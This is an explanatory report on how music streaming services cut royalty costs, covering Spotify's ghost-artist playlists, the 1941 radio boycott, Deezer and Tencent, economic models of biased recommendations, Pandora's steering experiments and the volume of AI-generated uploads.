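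Accounts of the book also differ on who commissioned the music. TechYes said Spotify did, whereas KQED described deals with companies that hired the musicians themselves. If KQED is right, Spotify could fill a playlist with cheap music by invented artists without inventing the artists itself. Either way, the purpose was to divert streamshare to music that costs the company less, according to Bonini's Italian review, *Quanto costa la playlist perfetta*.

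Spotify may not have created the demand for background music. Pixel Envy's critical review, *‘Mood Machine’*, points out that people used the radio as background for decades and that YouTube's nonstop streams of relaxing beats helped make the style popular. Rose (2025), in *Against the Stream*, found little evidence that listeners noticed or cared what Spotify was doing, even though some of the invented artists had biographies, websites and social media accounts. If listeners didn't mind, Spotify probably lost very few subscribers by changing the music.

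Glenn McDonald, who worked at Spotify for a decade before he was laid off, confirmed the central claim under his own name. In *You choose the mood you seek* (2025), he described "the secret preferential treatment of particular lower-royalty background music" as one of three things he had fought against inside the company. The essay is mostly hostile to Pelly's book. McDonald complains that she never interviewed him and seems to have interviewed only people who already agreed with her. He also has a grievance against Spotify, but he had no reason to help Pelly, which makes him a better witness than another unnamed employee.

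McDonald also thought PFC did too little practical damage for its removal to solve much, and he spent more of his effort opposing Spotify's growing reliance on machine learning to choose music. He gives no figures for PFC, but his view is notable because he was an insider who disliked the program.

### How the musicians were paid

As far as reporters have been able to trace it, people wrote and played all of the ghost artists' music. Spotify was using ghost artists years before AI acts such as The Velvet Sundown appeared on the service. A jazz musician who worked for one PFC supplier in 2023 told Pelly about listening to existing playlists for reference, writing out charts for new tunes, then gathering a few players and recording several tracks at once. The supplier put the tracks on Spotify anonymously.

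Pelly found that these musicians received an upfront fee but rarely a share of the royalties. Most of them knew little about the supplier's arrangement with Spotify, and they heard nothing more after submitting the music and collecting the fee.

Epidemic offers better terms. In 2025 it paid $1,775 to $8,000 per track, plus half of the streaming revenue, and its average artist earned $60,000 to $80,000 a year, Höglund said in Music Business Worldwide's *Oscar Höglund talks Epidemic Sound’s revenue growth and vast reach*. But Epidemic accepts fewer than 0.3% of applicants, so its terms may not be typical. Its composers can't belong to a collecting society while they work for it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Epidemic Sound*, so a search of STIM's register, like the one that exposed Firefly's songwriters, would probably miss many of them.

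A flat fee can pay a composer more than royalties would. Chillmi's tracks averaged about a million streams each, which would bring in $3,000 per track at $0.003 per stream. A composer entitled to half would get $1,500, less than Epidemic's lowest fee.

### Spotify's reply

Pelly published part of her findings in Harper's Magazine in December 2024. Spotify responded with a statement, which MIDiA Research's *Background music is a short-term win for DSPs* reprinted in full. (DSPs are streaming services.) Spotify said that its editors choose music that listeners respond to and that rights holders license background music to it like any other music. It said that the terms of the agreements vary, but "none of those agreements promise placement on any playlists", and that artists may use a pseudonym. It also said that listening to these suppliers' music "has remained consistent, and low, over the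 past decade".

Most of Spotify's statements can be true even if Pelly is right. Spotify has said that terms vary, which is consistent with some suppliers licensing their music at a low rate. Its 2017 claim that it pays royalties on these tracks "just like" on every other track is harder to defend. If some suppliers were already accepting less, the claim was true only in the sense that Spotify paid them something.

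The statement about placement is also compatible with most of the evidence. Editors may well add tracks that their managers keep pointing to, even if no contract mentions placement. Spotify's statement does contradict KQED's summary, in which the suppliers accepted lower royalties in exchange for priority on playlists. In the same interview, Pelly claimed only that the tracks had special privilege and that senior staff encouraged editors to use them.

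Spotify's claim about the amount of listening is easier to believe if it meant a constant share of all streams rather than a constant number. A constant number would be hard to reconcile with Firefly's tenfold growth in revenue or the rise of the 50 names from 520 million to 2.85 billion streams. Spotify had a little over 60 million paying subscribers in 2017 and 263 million by the time of Pelly's book, so a constant share would by then have meant roughly four times as many streams.

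PFC's share of streams could also be low even though more than 100 playlists were nearly all PFC. Spotify runs several thousand playlists, and by 2023 many listeners were getting their music from personalised recommendations instead. But at Spotify's present size, even a low share of discounted streams could save it millions of euros a quarter.

Other claims conflict. Höglund said in 2017 that there was no special deal, but Pelly lists Epidemic among the PFC suppliers. The discount may have come later, or Höglund may not have considered the terms special. Music Business Worldwide's sources said in 2016 that Spotify owned recordings, but Spotify says it owned none.

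The report about Sandelin is less of a problem for Spotify than it seems, because a company can pay for a recording and let the musician invent the artist name. Spotify may have commissioned a few tracks in 2015 and 2016, then found that outside companies would supply similar music on good terms. That guess fits the dates, but nobody at Spotify has confirmed it.

### How strong is the evidence?

| Claim | Evidence for it |
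|---|---|
| A few composers release music under hundreds of invented names | Songwriting registers, and confirmation from Epidemic and Overtone |
| Their tracks fill large parts of some official playlists | Dagens Nyheter's playlist counts |
| Spotify favoured background music with lower royalties | Slack messages and unnamed former staff in Pelly's book, and McDonald by name |
| Managers pressed editors to add it | Slack messages and unnamed former staff in Pelly's book |
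| Spotify commissioned some tracks directly | Svenska Dagbladet on Sandelin, and unnamed sources in Music Business Worldwide |
| Spotify owned some of the recordings | Unnamed sources in Music Business Worldwide |

The size of the discount is unknown, and the suppliers' accounts are only rough evidence of it. At $0.003 per stream, Röhr's 15 billion streams would be worth $45 million, and an equal split with the label would have given him about $22 million. His company took in only about $6.7 million from 2020 to 2022. Spotify may have paid a low rate, but it is also possible that much of the money came in other years or that Röhr sold many tracks outright.

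Firefly's accounts suggest a smaller discount, or none. Its catalogue had just over 5 billion streams by 2022. Two or three years of revenue at $7 million a year would be roughly $0.003 to $0.004 per stream, which is close to the normal rate, though some of that revenue may have come from elsewhere.

Spotify declined to discuss its terms with Röhr's label, and it has not said what share of streams it considers low.

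## Have other music services replaced costly music with cheaper music?

Other companies have sought savings like those Spotify found in mood music, some of them long before streaming, but not all of their substitutions saved money. In 1941 most American radio stations stopped playing the best-known popular songs for up to ten months, and the society that licensed those songs had to accept about half its old rate. More recently, the French service Deezer planned to make its own functional music, and the Chinese company Tencent Music released songs with AI-made vocals.

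### The radio boycott of 1941

ASCAP, the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers, licenses songs for public performance. From 1932 it charged radio stations 5% of their advertising revenue, and in 1940 it announced that it would triple its fees, according to Radio World's *This Boycott Changed American Music*. TIME's *Radio Tunes Back*, published as the dispute ended in 1941, put the demand at 7.5% of the networks' commercial revenue. That is only 1.5 times the old rate, but the networks had been paying ASCAP nothing on this revenue, so the total bill would have grown faster than the rate.

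The 5% was a blanket fee, which a station owed however often it played ASCAP songs. One of the Justice Department's complaints about the dispute, as printed by the broadcasters' trade association (NAB, 1941), was that broadcasters had to pay for songs even on programmes without music. A station that replaced a tenth of its ASCAP songs with free ones would have saved nothing. To save money, the stations had to do without ASCAP, or convince it that they could so that it would lower the fee.

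Radio broadcasters started preparing to do without ASCAP's songs in 1939, when they founded Broadcast Music, Inc. (BMI) and set aside $1.5 million for new songs. BMI signed composers who had no contract with ASCAP and licensed their music to stations at a much lower rate. On 1 January 1941 the networks and most stations dropped more than a million ASCAP songs.

BMI didn't have enough music to fill the gap, and Radio World describes most of its early songs as third-rate. Stations also played Latin American music, songs whose copyright had expired, and the country music and Black popular music that ASCAP had considered beneath it. They played Stephen Foster's "Jeanie with the Light Brown Hair" so often that TIME joked that her hair had turned grey.

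The Mutual network settled in May, agreeing to pay 3% of its gross receipts for four years and 3.5% after that, according to TIME's *Radio*. NBC and CBS held out until October and got a lower rate on a smaller base, 2.75% of net receipts. NBC's deal set the rate for local programmes at 2.25%.

TIME estimated that the boycott had cost ASCAP $4 million in 1941 and that the new terms would cost it at least $1 million a year. At that rate the broadcasters would recover their $1.5 million in about eighteen months, not counting what they paid BMI for its songs. The stations gained most, because the networks now had to pay on business for which they had paid nothing before.

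ASCAP also signed an agreement with the Justice Department in February 1941 that required it to offer licences for individual pieces as well as the blanket licence. After that, a station could in principle save money on each ASCAP song it chose not to play.

Broadcasters kept playing the substitutes after the boycott ended. In 1942 a BMI spokesman told broadcasters that two-thirds of the music then performed came from outside ASCAP, according to the trade magazine Broadcasting (1942). He had reason to flatter the broadcasters, who had paid for BMI, but a figure from Mutual also suggests that non-ASCAP music remained common. TIME reported that after ASCAP songs returned to Mutual, they made up nearly half of its most-played songs. TIME presented this as a sign of how useful the ASCAP catalogue was, but it also means that more than half of the most-played songs came from elsewhere.

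Radio World credits the boycott with bringing country music and rhythm and blues to a national audience, so writers whom ASCAP had ignored gained part of what established songwriters lost. The broadcasters eventually lost control of BMI, which now works much like ASCAP.

The boycott was mainly a bargaining tactic, since the stations went back to ASCAP's songs as soon as the price fell. A streaming service with a contract like Sony's from 2011 can save money by replacing a few songs at a time, so it doesn't need a boycott.

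### Noise tracks at Deezer and Spotify

On 6 September 2023 Deezer and Universal Music Group, the largest record company, announced a new way to divide Deezer's royalty pool, starting in France later that year. Deezer (2023) said it planned to replace noise recordings, which made up about 2% of streams, with its own functional music and to leave that music out of the pool. Deezer's chief executive argued that the sound of rain or a washing machine was not worth as much as a song by a listener's favourite artist.

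Deezer would gain nothing directly from replacing noise uploads with its own tracks, because it left those tracks out of the royalty pool. If the pool were 70, the noise uploaders' 2% share, worth 1.40, would go to the other rights holders. Deezer would still pay out 70, and it would also have to pay to record its own tracks.

If Deezer counted its own recordings, it would keep the 1.40 itself. Deezer did not publish the exact formula, but Universal would have had little reason to support one that counted those recordings, because Universal's payment would not have changed.

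The gain for musicians was probably smaller than 1.40, because another part of Deezer's plan already reduced what noise earned. Streams would count double for artists with at least 1,000 streams a month from at least 500 listeners, and songs that fans actively engaged with would get a further boost. If every music stream counted double and every noise stream counted once, noise's share of the pool would fall from 2% to about 1% before Deezer replaced any of it.

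Deezer had another reason to remove the noise. Its catalogue had grown from 90 million to more than 200 million items in two years, and 97% of uploaders accounted for only 2% of streams. Music Business Worldwide asked at the time whether "replace" meant deleting millions of tracks. It is unclear whether Deezer deleted them or ever released the functional music.

Two months later Spotify announced that it would keep the noise uploaders but pay them much less. It set a two-minute minimum for noise tracks and cut the value of their streams by 80%. An eight-hour night of two-minute tracks produces 240 streams, which earn as much as 48 ordinary ones. The same night of 30-second tracks used to produce 960, so an uploader who had cut recordings that short would lose 95% of the income from that listener.

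Spotify said that the money would go back into the pool for other musicians. According to *Spotify has had enough of people ‘gaming the system’ to make money* (Taylor, 2023), Spotify expected its changes to help send them an extra $1 billion. If the money did go back into the pool, Spotify kept none of it, whereas it reportedly keeps the savings from PFC.

### Tencent Music's AI singers

Tencent Music Entertainment, which runs QQ Music, Kugou and Kuwo, is China's largest music streaming company. Tencent Music (2022) announced in its third-quarter results that it had released more than 1,000 songs with synthetic voices. It had recreated the voices of the late Chinese pop stars Teresa Teng and Anita Mui, and made AI singers with the voices of living stars such as Yang Chaoyue. The company presented its software, the Lingyin Engine, as a way to produce original content faster.

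An executive said in Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* that one of these songs, a version of "Today", had passed 100 million streams "across the internet". That count probably includes short-video apps and other services as well as Tencent's own. The company gave no such figure for the rest of the 1,000 songs, and one hit is weak evidence that listeners liked the whole collection.

The announcement covered only the voices. People may have written the songs and played the instruments, in which case many of the tracks were AI-assisted rather than fully generated. Tencent would have saved the singer's fee and, if it owned the recordings, the label's royalties, but it may have had to pay Yang and the dead singers' estates for the use of their voices.

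Tencent's gross margin rose from 29.6% to 32.6% over the year to that quarter, but there is little reason to credit the AI singers. Tencent Music (2022) attributed the rise mainly to controlling content costs, including payments to live-streamers, to lower operating costs, and to advertising and digital album sales. Live streaming, karaoke and similar services brought in more than half of its revenue, so the company-wide margin is a poor measure of what its music costs.

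Better evidence came in November 2024, when Tencent Music's finance chief, Shirley Hu, told investors that producing more of its own content was still helping the company's gross margin, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Tencent Music is using AI to create viral content*. Spotify has not said anything so direct about PFC. Hu's remark suggests that under at least some of its licences, Tencent keeps money when listeners switch to its own music, though the content may also have earned money elsewhere. Hu did not say how much of the content used AI.

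On the same call, chief executive Ross Liang said that an AI-sung single called "Fairy Town" had gone viral on short-video apps. In Music Business Worldwide's view, Tencent mainly wanted songs its rivals didn't have. Tencent's monthly users had fallen from 661 million in 2019 to 576 million, and a company losing users gains more from the listeners a cheap song attracts than from the royalties it saves.

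Tencent's more recent reports to investors give AI singers much less prominence. Tencent Music's report for the second quarter of 2026, *2026年第二季度未经审计财务业绩公告* (2026), described the company's use of AI as prudent and listed new in-house songs for the human singers Zhou Shen and Liu Yuning. Its third-quarter report, *2026 年第三季度未经审计财务业绩公告* (2026), highlighted K-pop licences, concerts and merchandise, but no AI-sung songs.

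Tencent told investors that making its own songs and developing artists supports its other sales. A song with a human star can help sell concert tickets and physical albums, so the cheapest recording isn't always the most profitable for a company that also sells those.

### Company-owned music since 2025

There seems to be no well-documented case from 2025 or 2026 of a large streaming service filling its playlists with music that it generated itself. Tencent has instead given its users tools to generate music. Its AI Songwriter turns a short description or lyrics into a song with vocals, which a musician can publish on QQ Music with one click, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Tencent Music lets musicians generate AI tracks*. By March 2026 its AI platform had attracted 10 million users and more than 150,000 professional musicians, according to Caixin's *AI Music Boom Tests Tencent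 Music's Business Model* (2026). If Tencent pays for these songs at the normal rate, they dilute other musicians' income without saving Tencent any money.

Two months later Liang accused competitors of using AI tracks that infringe copyright "to quickly fill their music libraries", as Music Business Worldwide's *If you thought the US music industry was concerned about AI* (2026) reported. Tencent has an obvious interest in making this accusation, because it pays for licences that a newer rival may not have. Music Business Worldwide's *Tencent Music investors see ByteDance’s Soda as a major threat* (2026) reported that Soda Music, an app from TikTok's owner ByteDance, had passed 140 million monthly users while Tencent's own numbers were falling. Even if Liang is right, tolerating infringing uploads is different from commissioning a catalogue, though licensed musicians lose listeners in both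 cases.

ByteDance owns a music library, EasyOde, but it serves people who make videos. It offers 60,000 songs cleared for use in media projects, according to Billboard Philippines. Marcus Schmahl, writing for the music-technology site Gearnews, noted that under the library's terms every track is either licensed or made by the platform. ByteDance had not confirmed that it used AI to make any of them, although its researchers had built a music generator trained on 257,000 hours of recordings. ByteDance could try to save money, as Spotify reportedly does with PFC, by putting tracks it owns into Soda's playlists, but there is no public evidence that it has done so.

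### Who owned the music, who knew and who gained

| Case | Who controlled the cheaper music | What listeners could know | Who kept the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| US radio, 1941 | Broadcasters, through BMI; nobody, for songs out of copyright | The dispute was public | Broadcasters |
| Deezer's plan, 2023 | Deezer | Deezer announced the plan | Other rights holders |
| Spotify's noise cut, 2024 | Outside uploaders, as before | Spotify announced the cut | Other rights holders, according to Spotify |
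| Tencent's AI vocals, from 2022 | Probably Tencent | Tencent publicised its AI singers, but it is unclear whether every track had a label | Probably Tencent; amount unknown |

Whether a service saved money depended less on owning the replacement music than on how it paid for the rest of its music. Deezer would have saved nothing even though it would have owned its rain recordings, while the radio stations saved money partly by playing songs that nobody owned.

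The services didn't need to hide the change either. Radio listeners could hardly have missed it, since their favourite programmes lost their theme songs, and Tencent used its AI singers for publicity. The exception is Spotify, where listeners to mood playlists had no way of knowing that an editor might have had a financial reason to choose a track.

Deezer and Spotify announced the savings that would go to other musicians in a press release and a blog post. When services keep the savings, they tend to mention them to investors, as in Hu's comment about gross margin and Spotify's disclosure of discounts in return for promotion.

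## How far can a platform steer listeners toward cheaper music?

Cheaper music saves a platform money only if people play it. A platform can steer listeners toward it through playlists, rankings or recommendations. Economists have modelled when steering is profitable, but there is less evidence about how listeners react. The best evidence comes from Pandora, an American internet radio service that changed the music mix for most of its listeners in 2014 without telling them.

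### Why a flat fee leads to biased recommendations

In *Streaming Platform and Strategic Recommendation Bias*, Bourreau and Gaudin (2018) model a single platform that carries music from two suppliers, A and B. Subscribers all pay the same flat fee and play the same amount of music, but their tastes differ. One person's ideal mix might be 90% A, and another's an even split. The platform knows each person's ideal mix and recommends a mix, which the subscriber then plays.

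A month of the ideal mix is worth the same to everyone. Any other mix is worth less, by this amount:

loss = *t* × (recommended share of A − ideal share of A)²

The number *t* measures how much listeners mind getting a different mix of music from the one they want. Suppose a month of their ideal mix is worth €10 to them and *t* is €5. Someone who wanted only B and got only A would then value the month at €5. A month of only A costs the platform €4 in royalties, and a month of only B costs €6.

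If the platform gave every listener their ideal mix, it could charge €10, pay an average of €5 in royalties and keep €5. It earns more by shifting listeners toward A. The most profitable shift, as a share of listening, is the royalty gap divided by the gap plus 2*t, which here is 2 ÷ 12, or one-sixth. Someone who wants half A hears two-thirds A, and someone who wants nine-tenths A hears only A. The platform has to cut its fee by 14 cents to keep its subscribers, but its royalties fall by an average of 31 cents, so its profit rises by 17 cents.

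A platform with a flat fee can't charge more for B's music and let listeners decide whether it is worth it, as a shop would, so it adjusts its recommendations instead.

Because the formula squares the shift, halving the shift cuts the harm to a quarter. A tiny shift therefore does the platform almost no harm, so even a small royalty gap produces some bias. If listeners objected to small changes as strongly as to large ones, a small gap would produce no bias.

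### When a threat is enough to lower royalties

Bourreau and Gaudin then let the suppliers choose their royalties, knowing that the platform will steer listeners toward the cheaper supplier. Suppose suppliers A and B both charge €8. If A drops its royalty to €7, the platform's steering raises A's share of listening from 50% to about 59%, and A's income per subscriber rises from €4.00 to €4.11. B then has a reason to cut its royalty too.

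The suppliers stop cutting prices when both charge €5, the value of *t*. Each then earns €2.50 per subscriber. A supplier that went back up to €6 would earn €2.48, and one that cut to €4 would earn €2.35.

Since the suppliers now cost the same, the platform has no reason to favour either. Everyone hears their ideal mix and pays €10, of which the platform keeps €5. If the platform couldn't steer listeners, it would need both suppliers to offer that mix, and each could charge €10, leaving the platform with nothing. The ability to steer therefore halves the royalties, even though an investigator would find no bias in the playlists.

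The result depends on how much listeners mind:

| *t*, the loss from hearing entirely the wrong music | Royalty each supplier charges | What the platform keeps |
|---|---|---|
| €2 | €2 | €8 |
| €5 | €5 | €5 |
| €8 | €8 | €2 |
| €10 or more | €10 | Nothing |

Subscribers pay €10 in every row, so the platform gets everything that the suppliers lose.

Listeners can also ignore the recommendations and search for music themselves. In the example, the threat still works if they would give up at least 43 cents a month to avoid searching. If searching took no effort, royalties would return to €10. Steering therefore works better on people who press play on a sleep playlist than on people who open the app to hear a particular band.

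In the model, buying a supplier adds to profit only when listeners are too fussy for the threat alone to work well. If the platform owned A and paid no royalties on it, B would stop competing for plays and charge €10 to the few listeners it had left. The platform would make €7.50, the same as its combined profit with A before the purchase. With *t* at €8, buying A would raise their combined profit from €6.00 to about €6.92.

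The suppliers in this model charge per play, but a platform that pays a share of revenue still has an incentive to steer listeners toward cheaper music, as long as those plays count toward total streams.

### Paying a lump sum instead

Biased recommendations also reduce what the platform and its suppliers collect together, from €10 to €9.86 per subscriber in the example with royalties of €4 and €6. In *Dynamic Recommendation Bias*, Drugov and Jeon (2026) argue that both sides therefore have a clear reason to replace per-play royalties with a lump sum. Once the platform has paid it, another play of B costs nothing, so the platform recommends what people like and the two sides can divide the extra 14 cents per subscriber. Netflix already licenses outside programmes for fixed fees.

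But Drugov and Jeon show that a lump-sum fee may not end the bias. In their model, the platform owns some content, licenses the rest from one outside supplier, and negotiates a new fee in each of two periods. Users learn which content suits them from the platform's recommendations. If the platform recommends its own content to a user in the first period, the user concludes that it is a good match. That user would then pay more for a service without the outside supplier, which strengthens the platform's bargaining position when it negotiates the second fee.

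The platform also gains when subscribers expect a lot from the full service, and it can raise their expectations by recommending whichever content they already think is better, even if that belongs to the outsider. This motive works against steering, and it grows with the platform's bargaining power. If the two kinds of content are equally good, a platform with up to two-thirds of the bargaining power recommends its own to everyone. With 80% it recommends its own to two-thirds of users, and with all of the bargaining power, only to the half whom it suits. A model with two periods and two suppliers is bound to give extreme results, so the direction of the effects is more believable than their size.

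Biasing its recommendations hurts the platform, because subscribers expect the bias and pay less in the first period. The platform would be better off if it could credibly promise to recommend honestly, but users can't see the bias and so can't check the promise.

For music, this suggests that commissioning tracks for a flat fee could do more than save royalties. If listeners got used to a service's own piano music, a piano music supplier's threat to leave would be less effective. No one has tested this on a music service.

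### Discovery Mode

Through a program called Discovery Mode, Spotify lets labels and artists accept lower royalties in exchange for promotion. They choose songs to promote, and Spotify adds that signal to the algorithms behind its personalised playlists. Spotify then pays 30% less in recording royalties when people play those songs in the settings the program covers, and the full rate for plays elsewhere. The program has since led to lawsuits.

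Discovery Mode reportedly brought Spotify €61.4 million in gross profit between May 2022 and May 2023. If all of it came from the 30% royalty discount, the discounted plays would have earned about €205 million in royalties at the full rate. That is roughly 2% of the $11 billion Spotify paid out in 2025, and a somewhat larger share of what it paid at the time.

A label that joins needs about 43% more plays in those settings to break even, because 143 plays at 70% of the full rate earn what 100 plays earned before. The discount applies to every play there, including those the song would have had anyway.

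*Dance to My Tune!* (Gambato and Sandrini, 2025) models the program with a smaller, cheaper label and a larger, more expensive one. The smaller label could also represent a supplier of ghost artists. People listen either actively, which takes effort, or in the background, where the platform picks the songs. When the recommendations get worse, people spend more time choosing for themselves. The platform biases its recommendations only if the royalties it saves on each play it shifts to the cheaper label exceed what it loses by annoying listeners.

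Suppose the smaller label charges €2.70 per thousand plays and the larger one €3.00. Moving a thousand plays to the smaller label saves the platform 30 cents. If the move also annoys listeners enough to lose the platform 45 cents, it leaves its recommendations alone. If the smaller label offers a 30% discount on the extra plays, its price for them drops to €1.89 and the saving grows to €1.11, so the platform starts to favour that label. The smaller label and the platform both gain, at the larger label's expense.

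Now suppose that annoyed listeners cost the platform only 10 cents. Before Discovery Mode existed, the platform already favoured the smaller label and paid it €2.70 per thousand extra plays. If the larger label accepts the discount, its extra plays cost €2.10, so the platform can save 60 cents by favouring it instead. The smaller label then has to accept the discount too, just to keep its advantage. Its payment falls to €1.89, and it earns less than before unless the number of extra plays rises by 43%.

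Gambato and Sandrini think the second case may be the realistic one, because studies have found signs of bias on streaming services that predate the program. Their model is also more favorable to labels than the program is, since it applies the discount only to the extra plays. In both cases listeners spend more effort finding music they like. Large labels also gain a further reason to sign artists away from small ones, because listeners object more to bias against a bigger catalogue.

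### Do playlists change what people play?

A platform can steer listeners only if they follow its recommendations, and many Spotify users do. By 2016, 40 million of Spotify's 100 million users had used Discover Weekly, a personalised playlist, according to Bourreau and Gaudin. Drugov and Jeon cite a finding that, among followers of the 1,000 biggest public playlists, 90% follow ones that Spotify curates.

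Luis Aguiar and Joel Waldfogel measured the value of a place on a playlist by comparing songs' streams just before and after Spotify's editors added or removed them. A place on Today's Top Hits, which had 18.5 million followers at the time, brought a song almost 20 million extra streams, worth between $116,000 and $163,000. This shows that editors can move plays on a large scale, but not whether listeners were less happy with what they heard or whether Spotify paid less for it.

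In a later study, Aguiar, Waldfogel and Sarah Waldfogel tested Spotify's New Music Friday playlists for bias. Editors rank new songs on these lists before anyone knows which will succeed. If independent-label songs later get fewer streams than major-label songs at the same rank, the editors probably ranked the independent songs too generously. The 2017 lists favoured independent labels by this measure.

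That would fit the models if independent music cost Spotify less, but the study didn't observe royalty rates, and editors may simply enjoy promoting unknown musicians. The test also covers playlists that people compile, whereas Discovery Mode works through personalised ones. Outsiders can't test personalised playlists in the same way because streaming services don't publish their algorithms or each person's recommendations, as *Streaming Platforms*, a summary from the German research institute ZEW, points out.

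### Pandora's steering experiments

Pandora's listeners choose a station and the service chooses the songs. American law lets such services play any recording for a per-play fee set by a panel of judges, or negotiate a lower fee directly. In 2014 Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels, agreed to a lower fee for its members' music, and Pandora agreed to play that music more.

Pandora then wanted to show the judges that it could do the same with the three major labels, Universal, Sony and Warner. Carl Shapiro, an economist who testified for Pandora, designed twelve experiments, four for each label. In each experiment, a separate group of listeners heard the label's music 15% more, 30% more, 15% less or 30% less than usual. The groups covered 80% of registered listeners, and a further 10% heard the normal mix for comparison. The tests ran for 13 weeks from June 2014.

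In *Steering Experiments*, Shapiro compared how many hours people listened when they heard more or less of a label's music. None of the six 15% changes had a statistically significant effect. Of the six 30% changes, only playing less Universal and playing more Sony did. The published version redacts the size of the effects, but Shapiro calculated that the royalties saved by playing more of any of the three labels, on Merlin's terms, would far exceed the lost advertising revenue.

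These percentages are relative to one label's share of plays, so they sound larger than the actual shifts. Universal normally had 34% of plays, so a 15% increase meant about 39% and a 30% increase meant about 44%. The biggest changes moved about ten plays in a hundred, and most moved far fewer. The judges wrote that Pandora could steer "at least 15% of its music", which overstates the result.

Still, a platform would raise its profit by a sixth if it replaced about 10% of plays with music that cost 30% of the normal rate. Pandora shifted that share of plays toward Universal without a statistically significant drop in listening. But it was replacing commercial recordings with other commercial recordings, and its algorithm still chose songs to suit its listeners. Stock music or synthetic content may be a worse substitute, at least outside sleep and study playlists.

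Pandora's method was also crude, because it raised or lowered the odds of playing each song from a label, whatever the listener or station. McBride, in *Written Direct Testimony of Stephan McBride*, argued that this exaggerated the losses, since a careful service would keep playing Mariah Carey to people who had built a station around her. McBride helped run the tests for Pandora and had an interest in this conclusion, but his reasoning is sound. Pandora had run similar experiments in 2013 and early 2014 to help it decide whether to make deals with labels.

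### How the judges valued the threat

The labels' side argued that steering could work only for the first label to make a deal. If four labels with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of plays were each promised 50% more plays, their shares would add up to 150%. In the Copyright Royalty Board's *Determination of Royalty Rates and Terms for Ephemeral Recording and Webcasting* (2016), known as Web IV, the judges accepted the arithmetic but not the conclusion, and used an example to explain why.

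A service pays label A $2,000 for a million plays, at $0.0020 each. A accepts $0.0018 per play in return for 200,000 extra plays, which raises its revenue to $2,160. The service would have paid $2,400 for the same 1.2 million plays at the old price, so it saves $240. Label B, which used to supply the 200,000 plays, loses $400. B can win them back only by cutting its own price to $0.0018, and then the service pays both labels the lower price without steering listeners.

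This is a real example of the process that Bourreau and Gaudin modelled. A witness called by the labels' side even said that joining the Merlin deal had been partly defensive, because Pandora might make similar deals with others. The judges concluded that the rates big labels had negotiated with on-demand services were too high, because those services couldn't make the labels compete with each other. They took 12% off a benchmark based on those rates when they set the fee for paid internet radio. This cut is the nearest thing to an official estimate of how much the threat of steering lowers rates.

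Spotify is less able than Pandora to steer listeners because its subscribers expect to find any song they search for, so it needs all three major labels. The labels have also protected themselves by contract. A Universal executive testified that it had negotiated safeguards because on-demand services could steer people to other labels by featuring their music. One contract quoted in the ruling barred a service from promoting another label beyond its market share without offering the same increase to the signing label. The published text hides the parties' names, but Spotify's name appears in the description. An economist testifying for the radio services also conceded that a label could defeat steering by demanding a lump sum up front.

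If clauses like these are still in force, they may limit how much Spotify can favour one record company over another. The ruling doesn't give the wording that determines whether they cover mood music from small suppliers. Four years later, the labels' side argued that Spotify could now steer many plays through its own playlists. The labels had a reason to stress this, since a stronger Spotify would make their rates look fairly bargained.

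### What happens when a whole label disappears?

In 2019 Pandora went much further. In five experiments that lasted about six months, it removed nearly all of one label's music at a time for listeners to its free service. Shapiro used the results to argue that Pandora could survive without any single label. In the ruling known as Web V, the Copyright Royalty Board (2021) again blacked out the figures, but this time the judges rejected the evidence.

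Their main objection was that nobody had told listeners that songs were missing. If Pandora really lost all of Sony's artists, for example, rival services would advertise the loss and the artists would tell their fans. Shapiro conceded that competitors would advertise it. Some listeners could also still hear the missing songs by watching an advertisement that let them choose their own music for a session, which may have kept them from noticing the gap.

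Pandora replied that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. That justifies secrecy in most tests, but the judges wanted to know how people would react to finding out.

The judges had dismissed a similar objection in Web IV, and the difference in scale explains why. If a label's share drops from 40% to 35%, one song in twenty changes, and few people would notice or care, whereas newspapers report the loss of a whole label. A service that gradually adds cheaper tracks to a study playlist is much closer to the small drop in share.

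### Why a few months may be too short

Shapiro acknowledged that 13 weeks can't show what happens over years. The effect of playing a label 15% more didn't seem to grow during the tests, and with Universal it faded. But when Pandora played a label 30% more, listening kept falling. Shapiro estimated that this decline would level off after about three months, which is when the data ended.

Losses too small to matter in a quarter can also add up. Suppose a cheaper mix drives away an extra 0.5% of subscribers every three months. After five years the service would have about 9.5% fewer subscribers than it would otherwise have had. That is close to the 11% loss at which replacing a tenth of streams would stop increasing profit for a company with Spotify's costs. A short test could easily miss such a slow loss, or the company could detect it and decide the savings were worth it.

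Listening hours may also be a poor guide to cancellations. Pandora earned about 80% of its revenue from advertising, so fewer hours immediately meant less money. A Spotify subscriber can be bored for months before cancelling, and moving saved songs to a rival is a nuisance. The experiments also followed only people who had already registered, so they left out anyone who decided not to sign up after a friend said the recommendations had become dull.

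Spotify is the nearest thing to a long-run test. Pelly's reporting on PFC reached a wide audience in late 2024 and early 2025, and Spotify has since grown from 263 million paying subscribers to 306 million. Nobody can know how much it would have grown without that reporting, but people kept joining despite the kind of publicity that the Web V judges expected to drive listeners away from Pandora.

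## How much AI-generated music is played, and do listeners accept it?

Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new deliveries on peak days. These tracks get only 1% to 3% of its streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent. The number of AI tracks delivered to a service is therefore a poor guide to how much people listen to them.

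### Uploads and streams at Deezer

Since January 2025, Deezer has run new deliveries through a detector that looks for faint, usually inaudible traces that generators leave in the audio. The detector misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human-made ones, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026). Deezer also sells the detector to other companies, so it gains when the industry worries about AI music. But Tidal's figure for this autumn, 43%, is not far from Deezer's.

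The detector found 10,000 AI tracks a day in January 2025 and 20,000 in April, according to Music Business Worldwide's *50,000 AI tracks flood Deezer daily*. The table continues the series with Deezer's later figures. The last column subtracts the AI tracks from the total that Deezer's percentages imply.

| Date | AI tracks a day | Share of daily uploads | Other tracks a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
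| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | Roughly 90,000 |

Non-AI uploads have stayed at around 95,000 a day since November 2025, so AI tracks have added to other releases rather than replacing them. The number of AI tracks may have stopped growing. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) still gave the figure as nearly 90,000 in October, though Deezer may have repeated its June number.

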